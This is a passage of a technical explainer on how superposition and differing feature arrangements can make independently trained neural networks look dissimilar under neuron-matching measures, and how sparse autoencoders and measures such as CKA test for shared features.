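# How superposition can hide the similarity of independently trained neural networks, and how sparse autoencoders test for it

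## Background: features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation on the given input. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If the previous layer outputs $x$, a ReLU neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$ has activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x + b)$. The activations of all $m$ neurons in a layer form a list of $m$ numbers, or equivalently a point in an $m$-dimensional space.

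Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps, each of which lowers the network's error on a batch of examples. The seed is the number that starts the random number generator, so the same seed always gives the same starting weights. In *PolyPythias* (2025), a collection of fifty training runs of small language models, the seed also fixes the order of the training data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) uses separate seeds for the starting weights and the data order, and reports that in a 300-million-parameter language model, changing either seed alone makes the final loss vary almost as much as changing both (standard deviations of 0.0076 for the starting weights, 0.0072 for the data order and 0.0082 for both). In what follows, "seed" means the seed for the starting weights, and networks with different seeds come from separate training runs that are otherwise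 the same, unless the text mentions another difference.

### Why neurons have no common order

A neuron's position within its layer carries no meaning. If two neurons trade places and take their incoming and outgoing weights with them, the next layer receives the same sum with its terms in another order. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes this as

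$$\sum_{j} a_{\pi(j)}\,\sigma(w_{\pi(j)} \cdot x + b_{\pi(j)}) = \sum_{j} a_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j),$$

where $a_j$ holds the outgoing weights of neuron $j$, $\sigma$ is the fixed function and $\pi$ is any reordering. A layer of only ten neurons has 3,628,800 orderings, all of which compute the same thing.

Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023) proved in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* that training makes every ordering of a layer's neurons equally likely, provided the starting weights within each layer are independent draws from one distribution. This is because all orderings of the starting weights are equally likely, and reordering them makes training end at the same network, reordered in the same way. Neuron 17 of one run therefore has no special relation to neuron 17 of another. With ReLU, the size of an activation is also partly arbitrary, because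 doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged.

Comparing two networks neuron by neuron therefore requires first matching the neurons in one network to their counterparts in the other, which assumes that such counterparts exist.

### Features as directions

It would be natural to match two neurons from different networks if they responded to the same property of the input. A property that a network represents is called a feature. In a vision network, a feature might be a curve at a certain angle or a dog's snout. In a language model, it might be the fact that a text is in French. The term is hard to define more precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) thought "any function of the input" was too broad and "any property a human can understand" too narrow. They settled on properties to which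 a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and conceded that this definition is slightly circular.

How a network holds a feature is easier to state, at least as a hypothesis: each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write the activation vector of a layer as approximately

$$b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i,$$

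where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on the current input, $d_i$ is its direction and $b$ is a constant vector. If $d_i$ points along the axis of a single neuron, that neuron alone signals the feature. Otherwise the feature is spread over several neurons. The network may need a complicated, nonlinear computation to work out that a picture contains a snout, and the hypothesis only requires that the result enter the activations as a multiple of a fixed vector.

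There may be exceptions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses representations of days, months and years that lie on circles in two-dimensional planes. Researchers still disagree about whether these are curved features or ordinary one-dimensional ones squeezed together.

### More features than neurons

A layer of $m$ neurons can store more than $m$ features by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. The directions must overlap because a space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to one another. Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, demonstrated superposition in a network small enough to inspect completely.

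Their toy model receives $n$ numbers, each standing for one feature. A feature is zero with probability $S$ (its sparsity) and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the input $x$ to $m$ numbers, $h = Wx$, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and reconstructs it as $x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T}h + b)$. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$, so we can read the learned directions directly from $W$.

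When a network has two dimensions for five features, the number it represents depends on how sparse the features are. If they are always active, the network represents the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and drops the other three. If each feature is zero 80 percent of the time, it represents four, in two pairs that point in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it represents all five, with directions that point to the corners of a pentagon.

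The reason is a trade between two terms in the loss. For a version of the model without the ReLU, Elhage and colleagues give the loss, up to details, as

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2,$$

with $I_i$ the importance of feature $i$ and $W_i$ its direction. The left-hand sum shrinks as more features get a direction of their own. The right-hand sum is interference: if two directions overlap, an active feature makes the other look slightly active too. Without a ReLU, interference always costs at least as much as an extra feature brings in. The ReLU changes the balance. Where two directions point away from each other, the false reading is negative and the ReLU deletes it, and a negative bias can do the same for small positive readings. What remains is the harm done when several features are active at once, and sparsity makes that rare.

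Shi and colleagues give a small example of superposition. Two features are each independently on (1) with probability $p$ and otherwise off (0), and both are stored in the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. Reading them back as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ works unless both are on, in which case $h = 0$ and both are read as off. The expected squared error is therefore $2p^2$. Storing only $f_1$ and always reading $f_2$ as off gives an expected squared error of $p$. Superposition has the lower error whenever $p$ is below one half, and at $p = 0.05$ its error is one tenth as large.

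*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) has since confirmed the effect mathematically in general form. It analyses a near copy of the toy model, with equally important features, no bias and a power function in place of the ReLU. With a cubic function, perpendicular directions can lower the loss by at most order $pm$, where $p$ is now the probability that a feature is active. Overlapping directions lower it by order $pm^3$ if there are more than $m^3$ features and they are sparse enough.

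### What this does to single neurons

If a layer holds more features than it has neurons, the features cannot all have their own neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) attributes this to the pigeonhole principle. Some neurons must therefore respond to several features, which may be unrelated. A neuron that responds to several features is called polysemantic, and one that responds to a single feature is called monosemantic.

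Elhage and colleagues observed the change in a second toy model, which also has a ReLU on the compressed layer so that its units behave like the neurons of a real network. The model had ten features and five neurons. When features were active at least half the time, each neuron represented one feature. When they were active between 20 and 50 percent of the time, the three most important features each had their own neuron, while the next three shared the remaining two. At 5 to 8 percent, the five neurons represented eight features and every neuron was polysemantic. These results come from the best of a thousand training runs per setting, and the added ReLU has no real use in the task, so the exact patterns are probably weak evidence about larger networks.

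Polysemantic neurons are common in real neural networks. Bricken and colleagues mention a neuron in the vision network Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Superposition could explain such neurons, because features that seldom occur together can share a neuron with little interference.

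Superposition predicts polysemantic neurons, but finding them does not establish superposition, because they can arise in other ways. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie along the axes of two neurons, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, even though the directions are still perpendicular and do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues give a case with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next word. The loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so minimizing the loss favors a polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

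### One set of features, two arrangements

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, condense the picture into one equation:

$$y = Az.$$

Here $z$ lists the $n$ feature values on a given input, most of them zero, and $y$ lists the $m$ activations, with $m < n$. The mixing matrix $A$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns. Column $i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and row $j$ lists how strongly neuron $j$ responds to each feature. $A$ describes what *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) calls a network's superposition arrangement.

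Nothing so far singles out one $A$. Suppose two networks each store the same three features in two neurons, with the three directions 120 degrees apart, but the second network's directions are turned by 30 degrees relative to the first's:

$$A_a = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 0.87 & -0.87 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_b = \begin{pmatrix} 0.87 & -0.87 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first neuron in network $a$ rises with feature 1 and falls as either of the other two features increases. No neuron in network $b$ responds this way. But whenever only one feature is active, $\mathrm{ReLU}(A^{\mathsf T}y)$, computed with each network's own $A$, recovers that feature's value exactly in both networks. The two networks hold the same information about the same features, even though no neuron in one matches a neuron in the other.

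When the neurons of two networks do not match, the networks may have learned different features, or the same features in different arrangements. A similarity score computed from the activations $y$ is not enough to determine which, because $y$ depends on both $z$ and $A$.

### Sparse autoencoders

Separating the two requires an estimate of $z$, but in a real network only $y$ is observable. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small, separate network that learns to rewrite the activations of the network under study as a combination of a few active units out of many. These units are called latents. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI developed the TopK version for language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). It works as follows.

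The encoder takes an activation vector $y$, subtracts a learned constant vector $b_{\text{pre}}$ and multiplies by a matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$. This gives one score per latent, and there are usually many more latents than neurons. The autoencoder then keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets all others to zero:

$$c = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(y - b_{\text{pre}})\big).$$

The resulting code $c$ has at most $k$ nonzero entries. From it the decoder rebuilds the activations as

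$$\hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,c + b_{\text{pre}},$$

which amounts to adding up $k$ columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, each scaled by its entry in the code. Training adjusts the matrices and $b_{\text{pre}}$ to minimise the reconstruction loss $\lVert y - \hat y\rVert^2$ over a large number of recorded activations. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion for a layer of 512 neurons, and examined most closely an autoencoder with 4,096 latents. Their design was an earlier one that has a ReLU in place of the TopK step and adds a penalty on the size of the code's entries. The penalty does make the code sparse, but it also pulls every active value towards zero, and the experimenter cannot set the number of active latents directly.

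Many latents stop activating during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not been active for 10 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), and found that up to 90 percent died when they took no countermeasures. They cut this to 7 percent in an autoencoder with 16 million latents by starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. Researchers are still studying the causes. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traces part of the problem to individual dimensions with extreme activations.

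We can hope that latents correspond to features because the decoder, $\hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,c$ apart from a constant, has the same form as the superposition equation, $y = Az$. If the activations really are sums of a few columns of $A$, then an autoencoder trained to rebuild them from a few columns of its own should tend to learn the columns of $A$. Each latent would then stand for one feature, and $c$ would match $z$ up to order and scale. Recovering a longer vector from a shorter one is impossible in general. It works here only because the longer vector is sparse, and only under conditions described later. Exact solutions can take a great deal of computation, which is partly why Bricken and colleagues chose a simple encoder. They were also concerned that a stronger method might recover features that the network itself cannot access.

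The hope can fail because no term in the loss refers to features. The experimenter chooses the number of latents without knowing $n$. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide autoencoder with $k = 1$ could reconstruct everything perfectly by covering the space densely with latents, and would reveal no structure. An autoencoder of ordinary size can score well on the usual evaluations even when it splits one feature among several latents. Shi and colleagues therefore treat the decoder's columns only as candidates for the network's feature directions. The autoencoder also starts from random weights, so its latents depend on the seed and their order is arbitrary, as is true of neurons.

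## How similarity between networks is measured, and what neuron-level comparisons found

To compare networks $a$ and $b$, an experimenter runs the same $N$ inputs through both and records the activations of one layer in each. This gives two tables, $Y_a$ and $Y_b$, in which each row is the layer's activation vector on one input and each column is one neuron's activations over all inputs. The experimenter usually subtracts each column's mean so that constant offsets do not count as differences. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than thirty ways of turning such tables into a score and classifies them by which changes to a network leave the score the same. The measures that matter for superposition either pair single neurons or compare whole layers.

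### Unit matching

Unit matching starts from the correlation between neuron $i$ of network $a$ and neuron $j$ of network $b$. If $u_i$ and $v_j$ are their columns, with means subtracted, the correlation is

$$r_{ij} = \frac{u_i \cdot v_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert v_j\rVert}.$$

The simplest score for a single neuron is its highest pairwise correlation, $\max_j r_{ij}$. Averaging this over the $m_a$ neurons of network $a$ gives the semi-matching score:

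$$s_{\text{semi}} = \frac{1}{m_a}\sum_i \max_j r_{ij}.$$

In semi-matching, several neurons of network $a$ may share a partner in network $b$, and some neurons of $b$ may have none. The score therefore depends on which network comes first, and it favours wide layers. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, illustrate the problem with two networks of three neurons each that have nothing in common, and a third network that contains copies of all six neurons. Semi-matching from either small network to the large one gives a perfect score of 1, although the small networks score 0 against each other.

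One-to-one permutation matching uses every neuron exactly once. For two layers of $m$ neurons it is

$$s_{\text{perm}} = \frac{1}{m}\max_{\pi}\sum_i r_{i\pi(i)},$$

where $\pi$ runs over all ways of pairing them up. Standard algorithms find the best pairing without trying them all.

Soft matching extends this to layers of different widths by treating the pairing as a transport problem. Each neuron of $a$ is a warehouse that holds $1/m_a$ of the goods, each neuron of $b$ must receive $1/m_b$, and $P_{ij} \ge 0$ is the amount that goes from $i$ to $j$. The score is that of the best shipping plan:

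$$s_{\text{soft}} = \max_{P}\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, r_{ij}.$$

When the two layers have the same number of neurons, at least one optimal plan matches each neuron to a single neuron in the other layer, so the soft-matching score equals the one-to-one matching score. In Khosla and Williams's example, soft matching gives a score of 0.5 between each small network and the large one, because half of the large network's neurons have no counterpart in the small network.

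A recent variant, in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), keeps a pair only if each neuron is the other's nearest match.

### Linear measures

Linear regression asks how well weighted sums of one network's neurons reproduce the other's activations. With $b$ as the predictor, the score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_B \lVert Y_a - Y_b B\rVert_F^2}{\lVert Y_a\rVert_F^2},$$

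where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. It equals 1 if every neuron of $a$ is an exact weighted sum of neurons of $b$.

Linear CKA (centered kernel alignment) comes from Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y_b^{\mathsf T} Y_a\rVert_F^2}{\lVert Y_a^{\mathsf T} Y_a\rVert_F\,\lVert Y_b^{\mathsf T} Y_b\rVert_F}.$$

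The numerator of CKA is the sum of the squared dot products between every column of $Y_a$ and every column of $Y_b$. We can get the same number by making an $N \times N$ table for each network of the dot products between its activations for every pair of inputs, then multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding up the results. CKA is therefore high when inputs that have similar activations in one network also have similar activations in the other.

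Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which neuroscientists developed earlier, uses the same idea. It computes the dissimilarity of every pair of inputs within each network and then correlates the two lists of dissimilarities. *Representational geometry* explains that this removes the need to match units in one system to units in the other.

The linear measures give the same score after a rotation of either layer. A rotation here means any change of axes, including a reflection, that preserves all distances and angles between activation vectors. After a rotation, each neuron's activation is a weighted sum of the old activations. RSA scores stay the same only if RSA uses a suitable dissimilarity, such as Euclidean distance. The original version used correlations between activation vectors, which Klabunde and colleagues note can change under rotation. Below, RSA means a version that rotation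 leaves unchanged.

| Measure | Reordering neurons | Rescaling one neuron | Rotating a layer | Same in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-matching | no effect | no effect | changes score | no |
| One-to-one matching | no effect | no effect | changes score | yes |
| Soft matching | no effect | no effect | changes score | yes |
| Linear regression | no effect | matters only in the predicted layer | no effect | no |
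| Linear CKA | no effect | changes score | no effect | yes |
| RSA (Euclidean) | no effect | changes score | no effect | yes |

In the previous section's example, two networks each stored three features in two neurons, and network $b$'s directions were those of network $a$ rotated by 30 degrees. Every linear measure therefore gives 1. But if the features are uncorrelated and vary equally, each neuron's correlation with its best match is only 0.87 (the cosine of 30 degrees), so all three matching scores are 0.87. In a layer of thousands of neurons, a random rotation lowers these scores far more, because it turns each neuron into a mix of all the new ones, with only a small weight on each.

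Researchers disagree about whether a rotation should count as a difference. Kornblith and colleagues argued that it should not, because if the starting weights have no preferred direction, training on rotated activations leads to the same distribution of outcomes. They also argued against ignoring every invertible linear map, because a measure that does so cannot distinguish between layers once they have enough neurons to give every input an independent activation vector. Khosla and Williams object that functions such as ReLU act on each neuron separately, which may make the neurons' own axes special.

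### Whole layers look alike across seeds

Kornblith and colleagues tested their measure on ten image networks of ten layers each, trained from different starting weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which they expected to be at the same depth. The most similar layer was at the same depth in 99.3 percent of cases when they measured similarity with linear CKA, but in only 45.4 percent when they used linear regression.

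This is good evidence that separately trained networks have something in common, but not that they share most of their features. CKA gives the most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, so networks could differ in many weaker features without much effect on the score. In the 64-unit layer just before the output, the two networks shared a subspace of only about ten dimensions, one for each class.

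A low score also does not prove that the networks' features differ. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that unequal scaling and duplicated or redundant features affect linear CKA and RSA scores. Two networks can compute the same function from the same essential features without having a CKA close to 1.

### Matching units in image networks

*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) reported one of the earliest neuron-by-neuron comparisons of networks. Li and colleagues trained four networks modelled on AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, on ImageNet photographs, changing only the random starting weights. All four classified between 58.6 and 58.9 percent of the validation images correctly. The comparison covered the five convolutional layers, where a unit is a filter that the network applies at every position in the image. Li and colleagues correlated the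 units' activations over the whole validation set, then matched units between networks in two ways: semi-matching, which lets several units share the same partner, and one-to-one matching.

In the first layer, semi-matching correlations ranged from nearly 1, an almost perfect match, down to about 0.3. Good matches became scarce deeper in the network. By the fourth layer, 92 percent of the units had no match with a correlation above 0.5. The use of correlation does not seem to explain this scarcity. When Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear dependence, seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

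When one-to-one matching and semi-matching gave a unit different partners, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggested that the networks might use different numbers of units to represent the same concepts. If one network has six filters for human faces and the other has five, one-to-one matching must pair one of the six with an unrelated filter.

They then trained a linear map to predict each unit of one network from all the units of the other, with a penalty on the size of the weights. A stronger penalty forces more weights to zero, so each prediction draws on fewer units.

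| Layer | Units without a match above 0.5 | Prediction error, no penalty | Error, penalty of 0.001 | Error, penalty of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0.170 | 0.172 | 0.517 |
| 2 | 37% | 0.372 | 0.392 | 0.514 |
| 3 | 63% | 0.434 | 0.462 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 92% | 0.478 | 0.477 | 0.488 |
| 5 | 75% | 0.484 | 0.436 | 0.477 |

In the first two layers, a moderate penalty hardly raised the error even though it set most weights to zero. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 units was enough to predict a unit of the other network. In the first layer, a slightly stronger penalty than the one in the table left an average of 4.7 units but raised the error to 0.235. When Li and colleagues grouped first-layer units by these weights, they found small clusters containing several units from each network (four and four, for example) that seemed to span the same small subspace. They concluded that networks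 share low-dimensional subspaces but not the particular units that span them.

That conclusion rests on the first two layers. In the other three, even an unrestricted map predicted poorly, and Li and colleagues could not tell whether the representations differed or the map had trained badly. In the fifth layer, the unrestricted map had a higher error than the sparse one. This gives some reason to suspect the training, because an unrestricted map can copy any sparse one and so should do at least as well.

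### Universal neurons in language models

Nine years later, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison on a much larger scale in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They used replications of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, two language models from OpenAI, with five seeds for each. They ran 100 million tokens of text through the models and correlated every neuron in model $a$ with every neuron in models $b$ to $e$, regardless of layer.

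A neuron with tens of thousands of candidate partners will find a fairly good one by luck, or because whole layers rise and fall together on certain kinds of text. Gurnee and colleagues therefore computed a baseline. They multiplied the activations of each layer in the other model by a random matrix, which amounts roughly to a rotation, and looked for the best partner among the resulting mixtures. The mixtures carry the same information as the neurons, but no longer follow the neurons' axes. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is the amount by which real neurons beat mixtures, averaged over the four other models:

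$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k \in \{b,c,d,e\}}\Big(\max_j r_{ij}^{(k)} - \max_j \bar r_{ij}^{(k)}\Big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the correlation with a mixture. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5.

Very few neurons qualified as universal. The share was 4.16 percent in GPT-2 small, 1.26 percent in Pythia-160M, which belongs to another family of language models, and 1.27 percent in GPT-2 medium (1,253 of 98,304, which the paper prints as 1.23 percent). Size alone cannot explain the gap between GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, which are close in size, though Gurnee and colleagues wondered whether universal neurons become rarer as models grow.

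These percentages are not comparable with those of Li and colleagues, because Gurnee and colleagues used a much stricter test. A neuron with a correlation of 0.7 fails if a random mixture reaches 0.3. They acknowledge that their threshold is arbitrary. The ranking of neurons seems more reliable, since a neuron with a good counterpart in one model usually had one in all of them. The gap between a neuron's best and worst results across the four models averaged 0.05 for all neurons and 0.1 for universal neurons.

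### What marks universal neurons out

Universal neurons are active less often than other neurons in their layer. Their inputs to the activation function are strongly skewed, usually negative but occasionally very positive, while those of other neurons mostly follow a bell curve. Many universal neurons are also easy to interpret. Some respond to a single word, and others to tokens that begin with a certain letter (18 of the 26 letters have such a neuron), to a comma just before the current token, or to places in Canada.

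We would expect this if most neurons carry several features each. If a neuron's row in the mixing matrix $A$ has one large entry, the neuron behaves like that feature, which is mostly off and sometimes strongly on. If the row has many entries of similar size, the neuron's activation is a sum of many small contributions, so its distribution tends towards a bell curve. A single-feature neuron can have a counterpart in any network that also gives that feature its own neuron, but a neuron that mixes features has a counterpart only if the other network contains nearly the same mixture.

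*Complete or Sparse* (2026) reports a similar pattern in vision. It compares four image networks of different designs and finds that neurons with higher interpretability scores tend to have closer best matches in the other networks. This held for all twelve ordered pairs of networks.

The neurons' bell shape hints at superposition, but it could have another cause. A rotation without any superposition, like the 45-degree example in the previous section, also mixes features within neurons and would make them look just as bell-shaped.

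### When universal neurons appear, and what removing them does

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2 small models through training, using 5 million tokens. They counted 4.74 percent of neurons as universal a quarter of the way through, 5.56 percent halfway through and 5.71 percent three quarters of the way through. These shares are not directly comparable with the 4.16 percent of Gurnee and colleagues, because they applied the threshold to each pair of models separately instead of averaging over four. Most universal neurons had evidently formed before the first measurement, and over 80 percent of them were still universal at the next one. The share depends heavily on the threshold. At the last measurement, it was 11.33 percent with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41 percent with 0.6.

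Setting the outputs of all universal neurons to zero substantially changed the models' predictions, most of all in the first layer. Nandan and colleagues report that removing all the non-universal neurons had little effect. Taken literally, that would mean a model can do without about 94 percent of these neurons, which is hard to believe, and the paper does not give the size of the control group. The experiment shows that universal neurons matter for the model's predictions, but it is weaker evidence that the others do not.

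### Three readings of the low numbers

The most direct explanation is that the networks learned different features. Li and colleagues thought their worst-matched units represented rare features that a network does not always learn. Different features would also explain why a linear map predicted the deeper layers so poorly.

The networks might also hold the same representation in arbitrarily rotated form, which Khosla and Williams call the arbitrary basis hypothesis. Unit matching would then give low scores and the linear measures perfect ones. There is some evidence against a pure rotation. In the first two layers studied by Li and colleagues, a handful of units could predict a unit in the other network, whereas a random rotation of the whole layer would require nearly all of them. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) looked for groups of neurons in two networks such that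 each neuron in either group is nearly a weighted sum of those in the other. If one layer were a rotation of the other, the two whole layers would match in this way, but Kornblith and colleagues point out that the largest matches in intermediate layers were very small. This test may be too harsh. In *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*, Johnson (2019) constructs a case where the match is zero although the two representations are isomorphic as vector spaces. But any two vector spaces of the same dimension are isomorphic, so his example does not show that the networks share features. The axes are also not fully arbitrary, since *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) finds that neurons match across seeds somewhat better than rotated axes do. Elhage and colleagues had expected only a partial effect of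 this kind, because in their account a function that acts on each neuron separately makes features more likely to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it.

Longon and colleagues propose the remaining explanation, that the networks share features but superpose them in different arrangements. When a layer has more features than neurons, two arrangements of the same features need not be related by a rotation or any other linear map. Unit matching would then give low scores, and the linear measures could also fall short of 1, just as they would if the features themselves differed. All three explanations may hold at once, for different features in the same layer.

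Gurnee and colleagues suggested repeating their comparison on a larger set of learned directions, such as those from a sparse autoencoder, because these are more likely than neurons to include a model's true features.

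## The argument, and why matching single neurons understates shared features

The idea that networks share features but arrange them differently can explain low matching scores through an argument with four premises:

1. Networks trained from different seeds represent the same features $z$.
2. Each network's activations are a linear mix of those features, $y = Az$.
3. The mixing matrix $A$ differs from seed to seed, and not just in the order of the neurons.
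4. The similarity score depends on the mixing matrices as well as on the features.

Therefore, a low score does not show that two networks have different features.

Only the last premise is mathematical. If we assume $y = Az$, we can derive how each measure's score depends on $A$. The other premises are empirical claims about what training produces, and they may hold for some layers but not others. Liu and colleagues therefore describe superposition and dissimilar arrangements as testable assumptions that nobody can prove in general.

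The conclusion would follow from weaker premises. If two networks could share features but arrange them differently, a low score does not establish whether they share features. A more interesting claim is that the low scores in image networks and GPT-2 do hide shared features. This claim requires that the empirical premises be true of those networks and that the arrangements differ enough to account for the scores.

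### Reasons to expect shared features and linear mixing

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, give a theoretical reason to believe both of the first two premises. They assume that hidden variables $z$ generate the data, that all of these variables matter for the task, and that the path from variables to activations loses no information. Under these assumptions, a classifier that reaches the best possible training result represents the hidden variables up to a linear map. Two such classifiers trained from different seeds would therefore represent two linear mixes of the same $z$.

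These are strong assumptions. A linear map into fewer dimensions always loses information about some inputs, so in superposition the "no information lost" assumption can hold only for sparse inputs. Ordinary training may also not reach the optimum.

Klindt and colleagues also tested linearity directly in a vision transformer, an image network. They added its activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball, and compared the sum with its activations for a picture of both. In ten further examples, such sums matched the combined picture significantly better than a baseline ($p < 10^{-5}$), while sums of raw pixels did not ($p \approx 0.88$). This supports linear mixing, at least for pairs of objects, but the test used only one network, so it could not show that two networks share features.

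A ReLU also breaks linearity whenever it sets a negative sum to zero. The equation $y = Az$ is therefore at best an approximation for neurons that give some features negative weights. Longon and colleagues found different arrangements in toy models but consider it unclear whether full-scale networks have them.

### The matching score as an overlap of weights

Longon and colleagues derived how one-to-one matching depends on the arrangements. Let $a_i$ be row $i$ of $A_a$, which holds the weights of neuron $i$, and let $b_j$ be row $j$ of $A_b$. (Their paper writes the matrices the other way round, so these rows are columns there.) Each neuron's activation is a weighted sum of the features, so the covariance between the two neurons is

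$$a_i^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma\, b_j,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features. Now assume that the features are uncorrelated and vary equally. $\Sigma$ is then a multiple of the identity matrix, and the correlation between the neurons becomes

$$G_{ij} = \frac{a_i \cdot b_j}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert b_j\rVert}.$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights, and it measures how much they overlap. The matching score is the best assignment on the matrix of overlaps:

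$$s_{\text{perm}} = \frac{1}{m}\max_\pi \sum_i G_{i\pi(i)}.$$

The formula no longer contains the feature values, so if two networks have exactly the same features, their score depends only on their arrangements. The score equals 1 only if each neuron in one network has a partner in the other with the same weights, up to a positive factor.

Flipping the signs of some neurons can lower the score as Longon and colleagues define it, although they say it stays at 1. A neuron and its flipped copy have a correlation of $-1$. Suppose two networks have the same four single-feature neurons, and we flip one neuron in network $b$. If the flipped neuron keeps its partner, the four correlations are 1, 1, 1 and $-1$. If it trades partners with another neuron, they are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The score is 0.5 either way. Their claim would be correct if the score used absolute correlations.

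The assumption about $\Sigma$ matters too. Suppose a neuron mixes three features equally, but one of them has three times the standard deviation of the others. Its correlation with a neuron that carries only the strong feature is $3/\sqrt{11}$, or 0.90, compared with 0.58 if all three had the same standard deviation. Correlated features can also raise the score above what the shared features justify. If features 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.6, a neuron that carries only feature 1 has a correlation of 0.6 with a neuron that carries only feature 2, although the neurons share no features. Liu and colleagues, who also assume uncorrelated features, acknowledge that real features co-occur, and expect their conclusions to hold qualitatively.

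### Pure neurons against mixed ones

In the simplest case of deflation, one neuron carries a single feature and the other mixes three features equally, including that one. Scaled to length 1, the mixed neuron has a weight of $1/\sqrt3$ on each of its features, so the overlap is $1/\sqrt3$, or about 0.58. For an equal mix of $n$ features, the overlap is $1/\sqrt n$. This lowers the correlation to 0.5 for four features and 0.1 for a hundred. In *Convergent Learning*, 92 percent of fourth-layer units had correlations no higher than 0.5.

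In this example from Longon and colleagues, network $a$ has one neuron for every feature, so it is not in superposition. Mixing alone lowers the matching score, as it does with a rotation. A low score is therefore no evidence for superposition in particular, even if we already know that the features are the same.

The formula also implies that neurons dominated by the same feature should still match across networks. Suppose a shared feature accounts for a fraction $c$ of the variance of a neuron in network $a$ and a fraction $c'$ of the variance of a neuron in network $b$, and the two mixtures have no other features in common. The correlation between the neurons is then $\sqrt{cc'}$. If the feature accounts for 80 percent of the variance of each neuron, their correlation is 0.8, even though the remaining 20 percent comes from different features.

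*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* applies this reasoning to networks of different sizes. It compares language models from different families, with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, and counts pairs of neurons that are each other's best match. The count grows roughly as the number of neurons to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has only about four times as many matched ones. The paper proposes that the most important features have neurons that represent little else and recur across models, while most of the additional neurons in a larger model carry mixtures of features that differ from model to model. Untrained networks produced few matches and no such trend, so the result depends on training. But the paired models also differ in design and often in training data, so some unmatched neurons may carry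 features that the other model lacks.

### When the low score is partly right

Longon and colleagues give another example, in which both networks mix features. The neurons of network $a$ carry features (1,2), (3,4) and so on, and those of network $b$ carry (2,3), (4,5) and so on, all with equal weights. If the last neuron of network $b$ combines the last feature with feature 1, both networks have the same features. But a neuron in $a$ and a neuron in $b$ share at most one of their two features, so every match scores 0.5.

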